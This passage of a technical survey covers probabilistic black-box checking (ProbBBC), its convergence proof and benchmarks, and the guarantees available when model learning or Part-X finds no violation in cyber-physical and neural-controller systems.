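Shijubo and colleagues prove that the learned MDPs converge, with probability 1, to one equivalent to the real system, so the strategies converge to the best possible strategy. The theorem requires the real system to be a deterministic MDP with finitely many states. It also requires the equivalence test to sample fairly: if the test ran forever, it would try, infinitely often, every path through the system that repeats no state. Uniformly random inputs satisfy this.

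Tappler's group had already proved that the learner converges on its own. The full loop is harder because steps 1 to 4 favour runs chosen by the current strategy, so it might repeat those steps forever and never reach the fair test. The proof rules this out. Once the table has enough data, the hypothesis cannot have more states than the real system, and each disagreement found in step 4 has a fixed minimum chance of adding a state to it. The disagreements must therefore eventually stop.

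The theorem describes what happens in the limit and gives no number of runs after which the answer is reliable. A tester who stops after an equivalence test finds no counterexample has only that test as evidence. A low reported crash probability could mean that the system is safe or that the learner has not yet found the states where the system crashes.

### How well it works

Shijubo and colleagues compared ProbBBC with an earlier method, ProbBlackReach, which collects runs mostly by following its current best strategy, sometimes choosing a random input, and then fits an MDP to those runs. They tested both methods on small simulated MDPs because they could compute the true maximum for these systems. They ran each method 20 times.

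| System and event | States | True maximum | ProbBBC, mean (worst run) | ProbBlackReach, mean (worst run) | Input steps used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine: top prize in under 17 steps | 471 | 0.510 | 0.507 (0.483) | 0.480 (0.432) | 15 million |
| Same, with fewer details visible | 471 | 0.510 | 0.509 (0.501) | 0.448 (0.344) | 7 million |
| MQTT message server: crash in under 17 steps | 62 | 0.815 | 0.808 (0.788) | 0.815 (0.811) | 3 million |
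| TCP network server: crash in under 17 steps | 156 | 0.771 | 0.768 (0.740) | 0.771 (0.766) | 1.2 million |
| Robot on a small grid: goal in under 10 steps | 35 | 0.618 | 0.617 (0.598) | 0.569 (0) | 4 million |
| Robot on a larger grid: goal in under 13 steps | 72 | 0.671 | 0.672 (0.656) | 0.068 (0) | 1.5 million |
| Two processes reaching agreement: done in under 20 steps | 272 | 0.250 | 0.251 (0.241) | 0.218 (0.155) | 4 million |

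ProbBBC's average was within 2.5% of the true value for all 24 combinations of system and deadline. ProbBlackReach's average was off by more than that on 12 of them according to the published figures, although the paper's text counts 11. On the larger grid, ProbBlackReach usually found no useful route to the goal. A method that mostly repeats its best strategy so far can settle on a poor one, while ProbBBC's learner keeps sampling transitions for which it has little data.

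Only the two servers represent a search for failures, and there the older method did just as well. Its worst run out of 20 beat ProbBBC's worst on nine of the ten server requirements, although some of ProbBBC's spread is noise from scoring each strategy on 5,000 runs. The servers are also easy. The MQTT server crashes with probability 0.1 on certain messages, and the true maximum crash probability, 0.815, equals 1 − 0.9¹⁶. The best strategy is therefore to send such a message at each of the 16 steps, which a greedy method finds quickly.

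ProbBlackReach also improves faster at the start in several of the plotted comparisons, by a large margin in one. This helps a tester who can run only a limited number of tests, because showing a violation doesn't always require finding the maximum crash probability. If a requirement allows a crash probability of at most 0.3, a strategy that reliably reaches 0.4 is enough to show a violation.

Some of ProbBBC's results depended heavily on running the strategy on the real system. Shijubo and colleagues also tried a version that skips steps 3 and 4 and relies on random equivalence tests. The average fell from 0.507 to 0.030 for the slot machine with a deadline of 17 steps and from 0.768 to 0.019 for the TCP server, but the MQTT result barely changed. Random inputs seldom reach the parts of a system that matter for an event that is hard to trigger.

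Hiding details made the slot machine easier for ProbBBC. In the second version, the outputs show only which reels have stopped on "bar", so positions that differ in irrelevant ways look identical and the learner can merge them. The learned machines had about 50 states on average, compared with 160 in the first version. ProbBlackReach did worse with less information because its recorded runs were too similar for it to distinguish states that differ.

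These results took far more steps than the deterministic method needs. FalCAuN found a violation of the car's speed limit after 448 simulations of at most 15 steps each. If each step took two seconds of simulated time, as in FalCAuN's car settings, 1.2 million steps would be 28 days of driving and 15 million would be 347 days. Computing time also grows quickly with the number of states. On randomly generated grids with 196 states, ProbBBC took around 3.5 hours to find a near-optimal strategy. Based on the fitted curve, doubling the number of states multiplies the time by about ten.

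### Trained policies

ProbBBC does not appear to have been used on a trained neural policy in any published work. None of the systems in the 2023 experiments has real-valued signals, and the condition that outputs identify the next state would be hard to meet in a physical control loop. Suppose a noisy glucose sensor makes an insulin controller give one of two slightly different doses, and the patient's glucose is then 140 or 143. Both values are in the safe range, so the learner receives the same symbol for two different states. Narrower glucose bands would separate these two values but not values that are closer together.

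Research on testing trained policies uses some of the same ideas with different assumptions. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (2024) also computes the highest probability of an event within n steps, but it takes the maximum over the policies an agent could follow in an MDP, while ProbBBC takes it over the tester's inputs. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) examines a method that treats the policy as a black box and assumes it is deterministic. The tester sets the starting state, runs the policy for a limited number of steps, and checks for a failure.

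A tester can often make a simulated loop deterministic by switching off the sensor noise and having the controller always take its most probable action. Ordinary black-box checking can then look for a violating input. Running that input several thousand times with the randomness restored gives an estimate of how often it causes a failure. The highest failure probability under any input strategy is at least the true rate for that input, because a fixed input sequence is itself a strategy. The deterministic search may miss failures that only the noise can trigger. Cameron and colleagues covered some of these in their insulin study by letting the optimiser choose the sensor errors, but such a search doesn't show how likely those errors are.

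## What does it mean when no violation is found?

When FalCAuN reports that a simulated car broke the speed limit, it has already run the input on that car. Apart from false alarms caused by coarse time steps, the report is correct even if the learned machine is a poor model of the car. The evidence is much weaker when FalCAuN finds no violation. The model checker has proved that the learned machine satisfies the requirement, but the only evidence that the car behaves like the learned machine is an equivalence test that found no disagreement. Accordingly, Pellen and colleagues write that the method stops and reports that it found no evidence of a violation.

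A finite set of tests cannot by itself rule out a violation. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain why in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*. If the longest test has N inputs, a system could match the hypothesis for N inputs and behave differently from then on. To conclude more, a tester has to assume something about the system. Waga's 2024 poster lists three options: a proof if the number of states is known, a probabilistic statement from random tests, and a guarantee that holds only in the limit.

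### Proof, given a bound on the states

The W-method, the test of Vasilevskii and Chow, proves that the hypothesis matches the system if the system has at most n states and passes every test. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) gives the three-part tests that exposed the heater's fault as P · I^(≤k+1) · W. Each test joins a prefix from P, a middle segment of up to k + 1 inputs, and a suffix from W, where k is n − m for a hypothesis with m states.

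The middle segments need this length to cover the states and transitions that the prefixes miss. If the system passes, the suffixes show that the m prefixes reach m different states of the real system, so at most n − m states remain. Starting from the states the prefixes reach, the shortest route to any remaining state never visits a state twice, so it takes at most n − m inputs. Following the prefixes with every sequence of up to n − m inputs therefore reaches every state. One more input tests every transition, and the suffixes identify the state it leads to.

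*Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) calls the gap n − m the number of extra states and uses it to measure the tester's uncertainty. Each extra state lengthens the middle segment by one input, which multiplies the number of tests by the number of input symbols. The table uses FalCAuN's six symbols for the car and assumes one second per simulation.

| Extra states | Middle segments of full length | Time to run each once |
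|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 seconds |
| 2 | 216 | 4 minutes |
| 4 | 7,776 | 2 hours |
| 6 | 279,936 | 3 days |
| 8 | 10,077,696 | 117 days |
| 10 | 362,797,056 | 11.5 years |

These figures are for a single prefix and a single suffix, but a hypothesis with 20 states has 20 prefixes and may need up to 19 suffixes. For a fixed gap, though, the suite grows only polynomially with the size of the hypothesis, so the method is practical when the tester knows that the gap is small.

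Vaandrager and Melse doubt that a tester can know a limit on the number of states in a black box, since one more true-or-false variable in a program can double that number. They also show that the same tests prove more than their inventors claimed. Instead of limiting the number of states, the tester can assume that every state of the real system lies within k inputs of a state that one of the prefixes reaches. For a learned model of a network server with 55 states and 13 inputs, a suite with k = 2 then covers systems with as many as 9,309 states, while the older theorem covers only systems with up to 57 states for the same suite. This stronger guarantee holds for the W-method and several of its refinements, but not for three other well-known methods.

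The new theorem does not help with the heater whose cut-off works twice, because the heater's states form a chain. The last state is four inputs beyond the furthest prefix, and there are also four extra states. Counters and timers produce chains like this, and a physical quantity that drifts a little at every step probably does too.

A tester with no bound on the number of states can still finish the suite for some n and report that the system is either correct or has more than n states. For safety requirements, Peled and colleagues state that either the system is correct, or the system and its shortest violating input are both larger than a size that depends on the testing time. For the heater, the suite for six states would support the statement that it is correct or has more than six states, which is true because it has seven.

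### A probable statement from random tests

Angluin's 1987 paper on L\* also describes a version in which random sampling replaces the equivalence test. Its guarantee is known as "probably approximately correct". With confidence 1 − δ, the final hypothesis disagrees with the system on at most a share ε of the input words. At the i-th equivalence test, the tester draws

r = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

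random words, rounded up, and accepts the hypothesis if the system agrees with it on all of them. For an error of 0.01, a confidence of 95% and the tenth test, this gives 100 × (3.00 + 6.93), or 993 words.

The formula follows from a short calculation. If the hypothesis is wrong on more than a share ε of words, the chance that r random words all miss the errors is below e^(−εr). The formula makes this chance at most δ/2 for the first test, δ/4 for the second, and so on, so the chances never add up to more than δ, however many tests the search needs. The formula doesn't depend on the number of states or input symbols, so 993 words are enough whether the car has six symbols or sixty.

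If the hypothesis satisfies the requirement, the hypothesis and the system disagree on every word that violates it. A pass therefore means that, with 95% confidence, at most 1% of words drawn in the same way violate the requirement. Violations can be much rarer. Random symbols produce the long spell of full throttle that breaks the car's 120 speed limit only about once in 60 million tries. A sample of 993 words would almost certainly miss it, and the 1% bound would still hold. Lowering ε from 1% to one in 60 million would take about 600 million runs at the tenth test, or 19 years at one second each.

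The statement also depends on how the tester samples the input words. Real drivers don't pick pedal positions at random, and a driver joining a motorway may well hold full throttle for 20 seconds.

This guarantee no longer holds when robustness guides the equivalence test. A genetic algorithm chooses new words based on the scores of earlier ones, so only the 150 words of the first set are independent draws. Those can show, at 95% confidence, only that the hypothesis is wrong on less than about 2% of words. If the search starts from the words that the previous test ended with, even those are not independent. A tester who wants both the guided search and the guarantee could run the search first and then test a separate batch of random words before stopping.

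### Convergence in the limit

According to Waga's poster, the search finds a violation in the limit, if one exists, provided the equivalence test would eventually try every input. For a system with n states, the search can find at most n − 1 disagreements between the learned model and the system. After the last one, the equivalence test keeps running until it reaches a violating input.

If the system has infinitely many states, its disagreements with the hypotheses may never end. A tester who restarts a fixed list of words for every new hypothesis might then never reach the violating word. Random words avoid this problem because every draw has the same chance of hitting that word. But they cover only the lengths the tester draws, and Waga's words for the car all had 30 steps. A guarantee in the limit also doesn't determine when the tester can stop.

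### Violations that never end

For liveness requirements, even a reported violation can depend on the assumed bound on the number of states. Peled and colleagues repeat the predicted loop more times than this bound, so a bound that is too low can produce a false report.

Meijer and van de Pol removed the bound in their version of black-box checking for LearnLib, a free library of learning algorithms. Their tester saves the system's internal state after each repetition of the loop. If a state recurs, a deterministic system will repeat the same cycle forever, so the violation is real. If no state recurs within a set number of repetitions, the tester draws no conclusion and moves on to the equivalence test. The method is sound (it never reports a false violation), but it can miss real ones. As Pellen and colleagues note, Meijer and van de Pol also check the safety part of a requirement first.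 For "speed always below 120, and eventually fourth gear", a run that reaches 120 is enough to show a violation without repeating a loop.

This method requires the tester to read and compare internal states, so the system is no longer a complete black box. Many simulators allow this, but a continuous process is unlikely to return to exactly the same state. A car at constant throttle keeps approaching its final speed, so its state differs slightly after every repetition of the input. Treating nearly equal states as equal would bring back the false reports.

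### The premises in a loop with a neural controller

Nobody has a useful bound on the number of states for a physical process with a neural controller. Digital storage gives a bound in principle, but a single 32-bit number in a recurrent network's memory can multiply it by more than four billion. Limiting the length of the runs also gives a bound, which is about 564 billion states for the car over 15 steps. A test suite for that bound would be pointless, because there are only about 470 billion input sequences of that length, and a tester who ran them all would need no assumption about the number of states.

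Waga's poster assumes that the system is a Mealy machine for all three kinds of assurance, but the sample size calculation for the probabilistic statement does not use this assumption. It requires only independent draws and a system that always gives the same output for the same word. If the system is not a finite machine, however, the learner may never produce a hypothesis that passes. If a hypothesis for a neural loop does pass 993 random words at the tenth test, the 1% statement still holds even though no finite machine describes the loop exactly.

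That may still be too weak for a controller that reacts sharply to small changes. The imagined insulin controller that overdoses between readings of 151.0 and 151.5 would fail on about 0.25% of random meal patterns. A sample of 993 patterns would miss the fault about 8% of the time, or about 78% of the time if the band were a tenth as wide.

All these guarantees, including the proof, also cover only inputs built from the tester's symbols.

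### Testing or proof?

Pellen and colleagues regard black-box checking as a form of model-based testing, whose main goal is to find bugs as fast as possible. They call assumptions such as a bound on the number of states "typically unrealistic", which seems right for a neural controller interacting with a physical system.

When black-box checking finds no violation, the usual argument for its value is that it still produces a learned model. Waga's poster lists reusability, explanation and theoretical guarantees as things that learning can add to testing. For a single requirement, though, learning adds nothing to the probabilistic guarantee available from random sampling. If 299 random runs all satisfy the requirement, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of such runs violate it, and this conclusion does not require a learned model.

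But the 993 words of the tenth equivalence test support a statement about every output symbol at once. If the hypothesis is right on 99% of words, any requirement it satisfies, including one written later with the same thresholds, fails on at most 1% of them. A tester with only the 299 runs could also check them against the new requirement, but the 5% risk of error would then apply to each requirement separately.

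This reply applies only to a machine that has passed a random test. The machines in Waga's reuse experiment came from a genetic search, so it did not apply to them, and most of their predictions about new requirements were wrong.

### Part-X's bounds

Optimisation-based tools have the same difficulty. In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) say that what to conclude when such a search finds no violation is an important open question. An optimiser concentrates its runs where it expects low robustness, so the tested inputs are not a random sample.

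Part-X tries to answer this question by dividing the input space into boxes and classifying them. It fits a Gaussian process to each box and classifies the box as satisfying the requirement if even a pessimistic estimate of its lowest robustness is above zero, and as violating it if even an optimistic estimate of its highest robustness is below zero. It still uses some runs on classified boxes, mostly where the model gives the highest chance of negative robustness, and withdraws a classification that no longer fits. It also reports an estimate of the share of inputs that violate the requirement, called the falsification volume.

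This approach covers real-valued inputs, including the values between a Mealy machine's symbols, and it shows where the failures are. But it assumes that robustness is locally continuous, and a few samples per box can easily miss a narrow band like the insulin controller's.

Results from the 2026 competition allow a rough check of Part-X's 95% bounds. Khandait and colleagues publish the bounds without analysing them in depth, and also report how many runs random sampling needed. Dividing the number of violations random sampling found by the number of runs it used gives a separate estimate of the share of inputs that violate the requirement. The figures are for the first input format.

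| Requirement | Part-X's bounds | Estimate from random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Car: engine below 4,750 (AT2) | 9.5% to 18% | 13% |
| Car: speed below 50 for 8 s at low engine speed (AT6b) | 9.5% to 29% | 0.4% |
| Five cars: last gap at most 40 (CC1) | 27% to 83% | 10% |
| Levitating magnet, 3% tolerance | 48% to 88% | 2.6% |
| Five cars: every gap above 7.5 (CCx) | 0 to 0 | 0.1% |
| Five cars: stretches with a safe last gap (CC4) | 0 to 0 | none in 15,000 runs |
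| Steam condenser | 0 to 0 | none in 15,000 runs |

Part-X and random sampling agree on AT2. On AT6b, Part-X's lower bound of 9.5% is more than 20 times the sampling estimate. If 9.5% of inputs violated the requirement, random sampling would need about 11 runs on average to find a violation, but it needed 251. Part of the difference could come from the input signals, if the two methods used signals of different shapes. That cannot explain the result on CCx, where Part-X gave an upper bound of zero even though it had found violations itself in nine of ten trials. Part-X counts only boxes that it has classified as violating, so the total can be zero when violations fill only a small part of a box.

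For the condenser, the random runs support a weaker claim than Part-X's figure of zero. With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.02% of inputs drawn in the same way violate the requirement. The same calculation gives the same bound for CC4, where it is probably still correct even though other tools found violations.
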